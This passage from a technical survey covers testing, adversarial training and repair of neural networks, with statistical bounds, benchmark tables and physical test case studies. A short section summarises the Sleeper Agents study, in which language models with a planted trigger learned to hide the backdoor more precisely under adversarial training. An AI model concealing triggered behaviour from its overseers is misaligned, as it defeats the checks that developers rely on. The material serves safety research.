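CC4 is the most worrying case for an engineer whose search finds nothing, because Part-X found no violation and put both limits at zero, but CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten trials with the same input format. Khandait and colleagues do not analyze the limits in depth, though they encourage other teams to provide such guarantees.

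### Sampling rare failures more often

In *importance sampling*, testers draw inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more likely, then correct for this by giving each failure at x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is now the probability density of inputs in use. The average weight per test, counting zero for every test that passes, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under p, provided that q can produce every failing input that p can.

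For "y ≤ 0.499" on the tent, suppose p is uniform between 0 and 1 and the testers sample uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55. Each failure then has a weight of 0.1. About 20 of 1,000 tests fail, compared with about two when sampling from p, and the estimate is 20 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.2%, which is correct. The three-node network also violates this property above x = 0.957, outside the sampled range, so its estimate would still be 0.2%, although the true figure is 4.5%.

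If the tests find no failure, the upper limit is 3w/n, where w is the largest weight that any input could have. An input that q never produces has an infinite weight, so a search confined to one part of the input space gives no limit for the whole space.

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into more common steps. For example, it can estimate how often robustness falls below 10, then how often it falls below 5 among those runs, and so on down to zero. If each of six steps has a probability of one tenth, the failure has a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 runs per step, estimating this takes 6,000 runs instead of millions. The method works well only if runs with low robustness lead towards the failures. This may not be true on AT6a, where the engine speed can hide the car's speed in the score.

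### Conformal prediction

The verifier NNV has a mode for large networks that uses *conformal prediction*. Kaulen and colleagues note that this mode can provide only probabilistic guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image.

The tester draws m random inputs from a stated distribution, computes a score for each and picks a threshold from the sorted scores. A new input from the same distribution then stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε, at a confidence level that one can calculate. If the threshold is the largest of the m scores, the confidence is

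1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

Setting this to 95% gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is the 3/n limit again. For the tent, suppose the largest output among 1,500 random inputs is 0.4998. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 99.8% of inputs have an output no larger than 0.4998. SobolBox returns "holds" on similar evidence, which is too weak to support that claim.

Conformal prediction sets its threshold from the data, so it does not need a property fixed in advance. It can also cover many outputs together. If each of 10,000 pixels had its own failure limit of 0.2%, the limits would add up to 2,000%, which is too high to be a useful bound for the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues enclose a sample of the network's outputs in a convex region and use conformal prediction to decide how far to enlarge it, so that one guarantee covers the whole output. A pixel counts as robust if its original label has the highest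 score throughout the enlarged region.

The guarantee applies to perturbations drawn from the distribution the tester chose. Robust conformal methods, such as the one in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), are designed to keep a guarantee when the distribution changes.

### Inputs that nobody draws at random

Statistical limits are most useful when a proof isn't feasible and no adversary chooses the inputs, as with wind or sensor noise. Many simulation models have no available equations, and Hashemi and colleagues report that deterministic verifiers do not scale to segmentation networks. In such cases, a failure rate under realistic conditions is better evidence than an unsuccessful search alone.

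But an adversary does not sample at random. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, PGD raised the attack's objective L by 3,072ε. If the network fails once L rises by 200ε, a uniformly random perturbation causes a failure about once in five billion tries. A billion random tests would probably all pass, and the resulting limit would be correct, but PGD would still break the network easily. A similar problem can arise without an adversary if an optimiser elsewhere in the system steers the network towards unusual inputs.

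Jeary and colleagues treat the random and adversarial parts of the problem separately. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but an attacker who alters the image can break this guarantee. One version of their method therefore uses a neural network verifier to bound the worst score that each calibration image could receive under any perturbation up to a given size, and uses those bounds to set the threshold for including a label. The guarantee then covers randomly drawn images that an attacker has altered by up to that size. This version requires a verifier that can handle the network, and loose bounds lead to larger, less informative sets of labels.

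## Training experiments: what adversarial training and repair achieve

Developers train a network on counterexamples to reduce their number. For image classifiers, researchers measure the result in three ways. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. *Attacked accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under every attack the testers tried. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so this figure is an upper limit on the share that the network labels correctly under every possible attack. *Certified accuracy* is a lower limit on that share, because it counts only the images for which a verifier has proved that the label stays correct.

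Most published figures concern CIFAR-10, whose test set contains 10,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range from dark to bright. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one ordinary network and 98 intended to be robust. The ordinary network classifies 94.78% of images correctly without an attack and 0% under attack. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the figures are 87.14% and 44.04%. In their 2017 tests, PGD with 20 steps left it with 45.8% accuracy, so later attacks have lowered the estimate by less than two percentage points.

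### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Many other defences failed once researchers attacked them properly. Some had made the loss flat or jagged, which kept gradient attacks from finding counterexamples that still existed. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though most of the developers had tried to design attacks against their own defences.

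Croce and Hein responded to such failures in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Three follow gradients, and the fourth is a random search that uses only the network's outputs, so flat gradients don't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The four defences at the bottom of the RobustBench list, from 2019 and 2020, have clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but none exceeds 1.35% under AutoAttack.

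AutoAttack can also be too weak. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies an adversarially trained network to suppress small deviations from the average feature values. RobustBench's maintainers list results for AutoAttack and for a gradient attack adapted to this modification. The last row of the table comes from their CIFAR-100 list.

| Original network | Attacked accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
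|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the modified network scored one to two points higher than the original under AutoAttack but lower than the original under the adapted attack. A gain of this size under a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of improved robustness when the defence changes how gradients behave.

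*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic test for misleading gradients detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. For networks without unusual components, AutoAttack's figures have some independent support, because *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that a differently designed attack, BETA, matched its results.

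### Larger networks and more images

Accuracy under attack has risen a lot since 2017, and much of the rise came from scale. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three leaderboard entries, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has entries with the same or nearly the same architectures, trained with one million synthetic images.

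| Network | Parameters (approximate) | Attacked accuracy, 1 million images | Attacked accuracy, 100 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |

The largest network has about 24 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores about 7.5 points higher in either column. Using a hundred times as many images adds two or three points, although the two papers may differ in other ways too. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported 67.31% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with only 20 million images from a better generator.

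The leading entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images, correctly labels 93.68% of test images without an attack and 73.71% under attack. The attack therefore changes a correct label to a wrong one for about one test image in five.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict accuracy under attack from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas level off at about 90%, and getting close to that through scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. In a small test, human accuracy on attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their labels. If that estimate is right, training should not aim for 100% accuracy at this perturbation size.

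Their network was still first in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. This is only weak evidence that progress has stopped, because the leaderboard may be missing newer work. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), all 98 robust models on it date from 2018 to 2024.

It is harder to tell how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the list, but the leader is also much larger. *VanillaBench*, a study of this loss, notes that averages over mixed architectures cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the architecture. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks, the ordinary one has 94.78% clean accuracy. One robust version has 93.69% clean and 63.89% attacked accuracy, while another has 92.16% and 67.73%. Both robust versions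 used at least 10 million synthetic images, which might have helped an ordinary network too, so the true loss could be larger than these differences of 1.1 and 2.6 points.

### Counterexamples near new images

Adversarial training removes counterexamples near the training images, but users care about images the network has not seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that a network can become more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on unseen ones, an effect they called *robust overfitting*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reproduces it with a ResNet-18 trained against a 10-step PGD attack and tested against a 20-step one. Accuracy on attacked test images jumps when the learning rate is cut after 100 passes through the data, then falls as training continues.

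A developer who watched only the attacks on the training images would have no reason to stop training. Rice and colleagues therefore measured attacked accuracy on held-out images and kept the weights from the peak. They reported that this alone matched almost all the gains that newer training methods had claimed over plain PGD training. Their WideResNet-34-20 scores 53.42% on the leaderboard, nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same number of layers but is half as wide.

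### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy at the same size

One RobustBench entry allows all three figures to be compared at 8/255. It is a five-layer network from 2020, trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | none listed |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |
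| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The worst-case accuracy of the CROWN-IBP network must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%, so no future attack can lower its measured accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The training that makes this narrow range possible also leaves the network mislabeling more than half of the unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is very likely more robust, but nobody has proved this, because only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy is known.

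Certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 has improved slowly. MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval bound, reached 53.35% clean and 35.44% certified accuracy in the 2024 paper that introduced it. Those results are about nine and three points higher, respectively, than CROWN-IBP's. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy.

AD-CERT, a newer method described in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack loss with guidance from an adversarially trained teacher network. In ordinary training, the target for an image of a cat is 100% "cat". AD-CERT instead uses the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image, perhaps 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", and trains the new network to give the same probabilities for the attacked image. If the new network gives 50% for each, the gradient for each score is the new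 network's probability minus the teacher's, −0.2 for "cat" and +0.2 for "dog", so training raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score. The other part of the loss is an interval bound on the new network. In a matched comparison, copying the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features.

Differences of a few points can also come from the code. Kaulen and colleagues therefore retrained published configurations of four methods, including MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, in a single code base. They certified the networks with a fast, incomplete verifier and reported accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what a complete verifier could certify. Readers can compare the two figures to see whether a low certified accuracy might come from a weak verifier.

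### Perturbations that training did not include

A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 has also trained against smaller ones, because they lie in the same box, but not against larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy under attack fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger than that.

Other kinds of change can fall outside the box. The limit of 8/255 applies to the largest change in any one number, called the ℓ∞ size. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench has a separate list with a limit of 0.5 on the ℓ2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under that limit, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times as much as 8/255. But changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, well over the limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains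 the other, so training on one doesn't cover all of the other.

*Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten leading CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ list. The standard deviation across the models was only 1.8 points, so the weakness seems common to all of them. Developers can include several kinds of change in training, although an attacker can still look for one they left out. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trained with three kinds and reached 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could use any of them, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

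### Language models

A text has no small box of allowed changes around it, so people or other programs have to search for failing prompts. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for harmful continuations that the classifier let through, and the team added these to the training data. The time contractors needed to find a new failure then rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software aid, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

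The team was more critical in a later assessment. They had wanted a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and wrote that they had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not made failures in random samples any rarer. They did not rule out the method, since poor choices in their training process could also explain the result.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a harder case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger. In adversarial training, they found prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger and penalised the models for it. Afterwards the models behaved well on such prompts but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger. The training had apparently taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. A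 developer who repeated the search would have found fewer failures and might have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

This result depends on the kind of adversarial training. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, a method called *latent adversarial training*. They reported that it removed planted behaviours more effectively, again without knowledge of the trigger. In both studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so neither study shows how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

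### Repairing the ACAS Xu networks

In all these experiments on adversarial training, some counterexamples may remain. Repair with a verifier aims to leave none. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested their tool, SpecRepair, on 36 tasks from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, with a time limit of three hours per task. They compared it with three other tools:

- nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network.
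- DL2 adds the property to the training loss but does not verify the result.
- Minimal modification uses a verifier to compute new weights directly.

The original training data are not public, so "agreement" in the table is the share of uniformly random inputs on which the repaired and original networks give the same advice.

| Tool | Repaired and verified | Median agreement | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|
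| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 seconds |

Minimal modification ran out of time on every task. nRepair was much faster than SpecRepair and repaired one more network, but it changed the advice on about one input in eight. SpecRepair ran out of time on six tasks, and the verifier returned "unknown" on two.

The success rates mostly reflect one property, which 33 of the 36 tasks share. It requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advisory. SpecRepair succeeded on 28 of these 33 tasks and on none of the other three. One of those three required five properties at once, and both SpecRepair and nRepair timed out on it. A proof covers only the property in the specification, so a repair for one property can create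 a violation of another that nobody checked.

Median agreement can also hide problems in individual networks. SpecRepair's median is 99.5%, but the detailed results give an agreement of just 14.5% for one repaired network, although its scores had changed by only 0.15 on average, about as much as in the other networks. The 14.5% could be a misprint, or the network's scores could be so close together that tiny changes alter which is lowest. The median would be about the same in either case.

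### Repairing image classifiers

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also repaired a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 nodes. Each of 100 tasks required the network to keep the right label for one image under changes of up to 0.03. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100, with a median run time of 164 seconds, while nRepair succeeded in 84 and DL2 in 10. The network's accuracy on test images fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%.

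Guaranteeing one image with SpecRepair lowered accuracy by almost two points. With ten images per task, SpecRepair succeeded in all ten tasks, and accuracy was 93.1%. With 25 images per task, it succeeded in three of four tasks, and accuracy was 93.5%. nRepair failed every task with more than one image. These tests don't show whether the accuracy loss would stay at around four points for hundreds of images.

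A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 was harder to repair. SpecRepair succeeded in 88 of 100 tasks, with a median run time of about 71 minutes. DL2 succeeded in all 100 but took more than seven hours. After repair with SpecRepair, the median accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 58.6% for the original network. Repair resumes training on the original data, and the original network had probably not finished learning, so the extra training may have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by the repair. Measuring that loss would require comparing the repaired network with one that received the same extra training but no counterexamples.

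### The right search inside the repair loop

In theory, a repair loop can run forever if the verifier returns any counterexample it finds instead of the worst one. Boetius and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They modified the ERAN verifier so that it could either search for the worst counterexample or stop at the first one, and used both versions to repair networks with SpecRepair's method. The tests included 34 ACAS Xu tasks and 50 tasks on a digit classifier.

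Repair more often took fewer rounds when each search looked for the worst counterexample than when it stopped at the first one. But each search took longer, and stopping at the first counterexample made repair faster overall in most cases. On the smaller networks, the two versions usually finished within 30 seconds of each other. The experiments showed no practical disadvantage to stopping early. Boetius and colleagues leave open why such repair loops usually end.

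They then changed the loop to use the PGD attack until it found no more counterexamples, and only then call the verifier. On the digit classifier, PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stops early, and it sometimes found more severe violations, which can also reduce the number of rounds. Ideally the verifier would run only once, to prove the final network correct, but it often found counterexamples that PGD had missed, so the loop had to continue.

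For linear models, researchers can check how many repairs a tool misses. Boetius and colleagues used 100 linear regression models from a learned database index, which predicts where an entry is stored. The property limits the prediction error. Imposing this limit at both ends of each model's input range turns repair into a quadratic program, and a standard solver finds a repair whenever one exists.

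| Tool | Satisfied, error limit 100 | Satisfied, error limit 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros, an earlier repair tool | 30% | 77% |

With the stricter limit, 28 models could not be repaired, and SpecRepair failed to repair 14 of the 72 that could. So even when a repair fails, a network of that design may still be able to satisfy the property. Neural networks have no exact solver to compare against, so nobody knows how many of the eight failed ACAS Xu tasks had a solution.

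### Repairing controllers from simulated runs

Repair can also start from the unsafe runs that simulation-based falsification finds. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) did this for six neural controllers, each with three hidden layers of 5 to 30 nodes. For every unsafe run, the tool searches for a *patch*, a short replacement for part of the controller's command signal that makes the run safe. In a cruise controller, for example, the patch might make the car brake earlier. The tool adds the corrected run to the training data and retrains the controller.

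Several patches usually work, and Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one. They tried the patch that satisfies the requirement by the smallest margin, the one that changes the command least, and a random one. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs that were safe.

| Controller | Before repair | Smallest margin | Smallest change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
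| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Safety improved in 12 of the 18 combinations and declined in six. The largest success was the first fuel controller, where unsafe runs fell from 146 to 4. The worst result was the first cruise controller. The tool had corrected all 318 unsafe runs among the 10,000 in the retraining set, but after retraining, about 2,440 of the same 10,000 situations were unsafe. The patches were safe, but the retrained network did not reproduce them reliably. Because the same weights determine every command, retraining also changed the network's behaviour in runs that had been safe before.

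None of the three ways of choosing patches was best for every controller, so the headline improvements of 0.4 to 14.2 points depend on picking the best one for each controller. An engineer could have made the same choices without looking at the test runs, because the method that did best on the retraining set also did best on the test set for all six controllers. The smallest gains, four or five runs in a thousand, are too small to mean much.

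Finding a patch took about 3 to 11 minutes on average because the tool has to simulate the system many times. For all the unsafe runs of one controller, this adds up to 14 hours to almost 12 days on one machine. The tool does not use a verifier, so even the fuel controller with four unsafe runs in 1,000 comes with no proof, and its remaining failure rate is a statistical estimate for random inputs.

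### Controllers with a verified certificate

Mandal and colleagues trained a controller to dock one simulated spacecraft with another while staying below a speed limit that becomes stricter as the distance shrinks. They trained it together with a certificate network, whose conditions, if they hold, prove that the controller does this. After each round of training, they used the verifier Marabou to search for states that broke those conditions.

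They first tried controllers of different sizes without certificates, in 4,000 simulated runs each. All except the smallest docked in nearly every run, but safety varied erratically. A controller with two layers of 32 nodes was safe in 5% of runs, and one with two layers of 64 was safe in 100%. By the 3/n rule, 4,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.075% on the failure rate, and only for starting positions chosen in the same way.

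For the proof, they used much smaller networks so that the verifier could handle them, with two layers of 20 nodes for the controller and two layers of 30 for the certificate. They gave each version of the method five 12-hour attempts for each starting region. The basic version succeeded once, when the spacecraft started within 1 metre of the target in each direction. When they fixed the certificate's value in advance on the goal and the unsafe states, all five attempts succeeded for starts within 2 metres, two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres, and none succeeded for larger regions.

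To cover a larger region, Mandal and colleagues chained several controllers together, each with its own certificate. The first certificate covers a small region around the target. The second controller only has to bring the spacecraft into that region, and so on outwards. With five controllers, they proved that the spacecraft docks safely from anywhere within 11 metres in each direction. The last controller in each chain needed 2.4 to 4.8 rounds of training and verification on average, and never more than 10.

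The fastest attempt at the 11-metre chain took 5.7 hours in total, and the average was 7.7 hours. Both figures count only the fastest of the five attempts at each earlier stage. Three of the five attempts at the first stage, the 3-metre controller, had failed after 12 hours. Someone with five computers could run the attempts in parallel and get similar times, but on one computer the whole process could take several days.

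### Size against proof

Adversarial training can handle far larger networks than anyone has repaired with a proof. The WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, the repaired digit classifier about 120,000, and Mandal and colleagues' controller fewer than 600. Each gradient step takes roughly the same amount of computation per parameter in a large network as in a small one, but a verifier may have to check exponentially more cases as the number of nodes grows.

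Adversarial training and repair also give different kinds of results. Bartoldson and colleagues' network resists known attacks on 73.71% of test images, but a better attack could lower that figure. A repaired ACAS Xu network satisfies its property for infinitely many inputs, including those that no attack has tried, as long as the verifier is correct. But the guarantee for a repaired digit classifier covers one image, or at most 25, while adversarial training improves accuracy on thousands of new images. If the network is small and engineers can specify exactly what must never happen, repair can rule it out. Adversarial training is more useful for tasks such as recognizing cats, which no such property defines, and for large image classifiers and language models, where an attack is often the only search that finishes.

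## Case studies: from simulated failures to physical tests and redesigns

A retrained controller can pass every test in the simulator that exposed its faults and still fail on real hardware, because the simulator may be inaccurate. After finding failures in simulation, a few research teams have gone on to diagnose the cause, redesign the system or run tests on a physical machine.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

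TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and at what angle it points, and a hand-coded controller steers based on those estimates. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit for falsifying and debugging systems that contain learned parts.

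Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The tests started it up to 8 metres to one side and up to 30 degrees off course, so the researchers gave it 10 seconds to come within that distance and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They chose the starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day at random. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, but explaining them was harder.

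Plotting the results against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning. The plane also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Performance was erratic on cloudless afternoons too, even though the images were bright and clear. The plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers repeated the tests with shadows switched off, which is possible only in simulation, the fluctuations disappeared. They also retried the counterexamples with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The plane then always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

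They retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the second row, which used no counterexamples, only images covering the same range of conditions as the tests. Giving extra weight to the trouble spots added a few points, but the network got worse on the rest of the runway and still typically strayed several metres at the intersection.

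Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network that scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more images. Ordinary extra images raised its score to 85%, images from the conditions where failures were concentrated left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. The counterexamples were more useful for diagnosis than as training data. The researchers call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They measured all of these rates in X-Plane.

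### Likely near-collisions in ACAS X

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of collision avoidance systems called ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of another member, ACAS Xa, which advises pilots to climb or descend and was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. The property tested was that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

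Some sequence of events can nearly always produce a near-collision, such as one pilot suddenly diving at another aircraft. Designers learn little from failures like this, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead of the most severe one. At each step, the search receives the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' random actions as a reward. At the end, it receives a bonus for a near-collision or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed. A failure that needs three actions of probability 0.1 scores −6.9 before the bonus, while one that needs three of probability 0.01 scores −13.8, so the first ranks higher. Monte Carlo tree search picks the actions by choosing the simulator's random seeds, so the system under test can remain a black box.

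The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one. The encounters started on courses likely to end in a near-collision, and the search then steered the pilots towards one, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS Xa had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters.

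Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this design flaw, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it, but the search found it without any knowledge of the system's internals.

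Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side to look for encounters that only one of them would handle safely. Among 27,000 paths from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 on which only ACAS X failed. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, but this delay also spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. Alerting earlier to remove those failures would bring back some of the unnecessary alerts. The researchers reported their results to the development team to inform such decisions, but they do not trace a particular design change to a particular counterexample.

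### Failures that are not real and failures that go missing

The ACAS X simulator assumed perfect sensors, so it could not reproduce any failure that starts with a bad measurement. It also assumed that pilots always obey after a fixed delay, and it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. Leaving out those alerts made sudden manoeuvres look more common than they are.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of error *false alarms* and *false confidence*. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop on a wet road. If a simulator calculates 35 metres, it gives a false alarm for an obstacle 33 metres ahead, reporting a collision that the real car would avoid. If it calculates 25 metres, it gives false confidence for an obstacle 28 metres ahead, reporting a safe stop when the real car would hit the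 obstacle.

False alarms waste time, but engineers can identify them by replaying the failures on the real system. They can't catch missed failures this way because they have nothing to replay. In the taxiing tests, X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so a search in that simulator would miss any failures caused by light rain on the camera image.

Developers sometimes use a fast, crude simulator for most of a search and a slow, detailed one for the rest. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a method that uses the detailed simulator whenever the two are likely to disagree, on the grounds that missing a real failure is worse than investigating a false one. Two simulators that agree can still share a mistake, which only a physical test can reveal.

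### An autonomous car and a pedestrian dummy

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulations with tests of a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5. They built a detailed virtual copy of a proving ground in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping and how long they hesitate. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a violation with the pedestrian in front of the car is at least a close call.

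Of 1,294 random simulations, 2% violated the property. The researchers chose seven cases for the track and ran them 23 times with a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Simulated result | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Assuming the runs are independent, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in the first row less than 1% of the time if the simulations had no bearing on the track results. The rates are very uncertain, though. With eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that recur on the track is about 24% to 91%. The sample also leaves out a second group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

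Some of the disagreement came from the experiment rather than the simulator. An operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting point. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. When Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again using the pedestrian's measured timing, the maximum difference between the simulated and real paths still ranged from 5 to 11 metres or seconds.

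The car's behaviour also varied between runs of the same test. Four track runs of one failing case had minimum distances of 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres, while the simulation gave 2.23. If a case fails in half of all real runs, a single track run will not reproduce the simulated failure half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. A fairer comparison would repeat each case many times in simulation and on the track, then compare the failure rates.

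The track recordings showed what had gone wrong. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner had switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. The study ends with these diagnoses, without a redesign or a second round of tests.

### A rover with noise on its camera image

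Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) ran more physical tests, with a less reassuring result, in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They tested a small LeoRover that follows a taped track, using a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. Their search placed up to ten small circles of noise on the image to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. From 600 noise patterns, they chose 30 that had made the simulated rover leave its track and 30 that had not. They then simulated each of these 60 patterns twice and ran it once on the real rover.

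Failures in simulation were a reliable warning, since 58 of the 61 simulated runs that ended in failure involved a pattern that also made the real rover fail. But 28 of the 59 simulated runs that ended safely also involved such a pattern, so a safe result was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the real rover would be safe.

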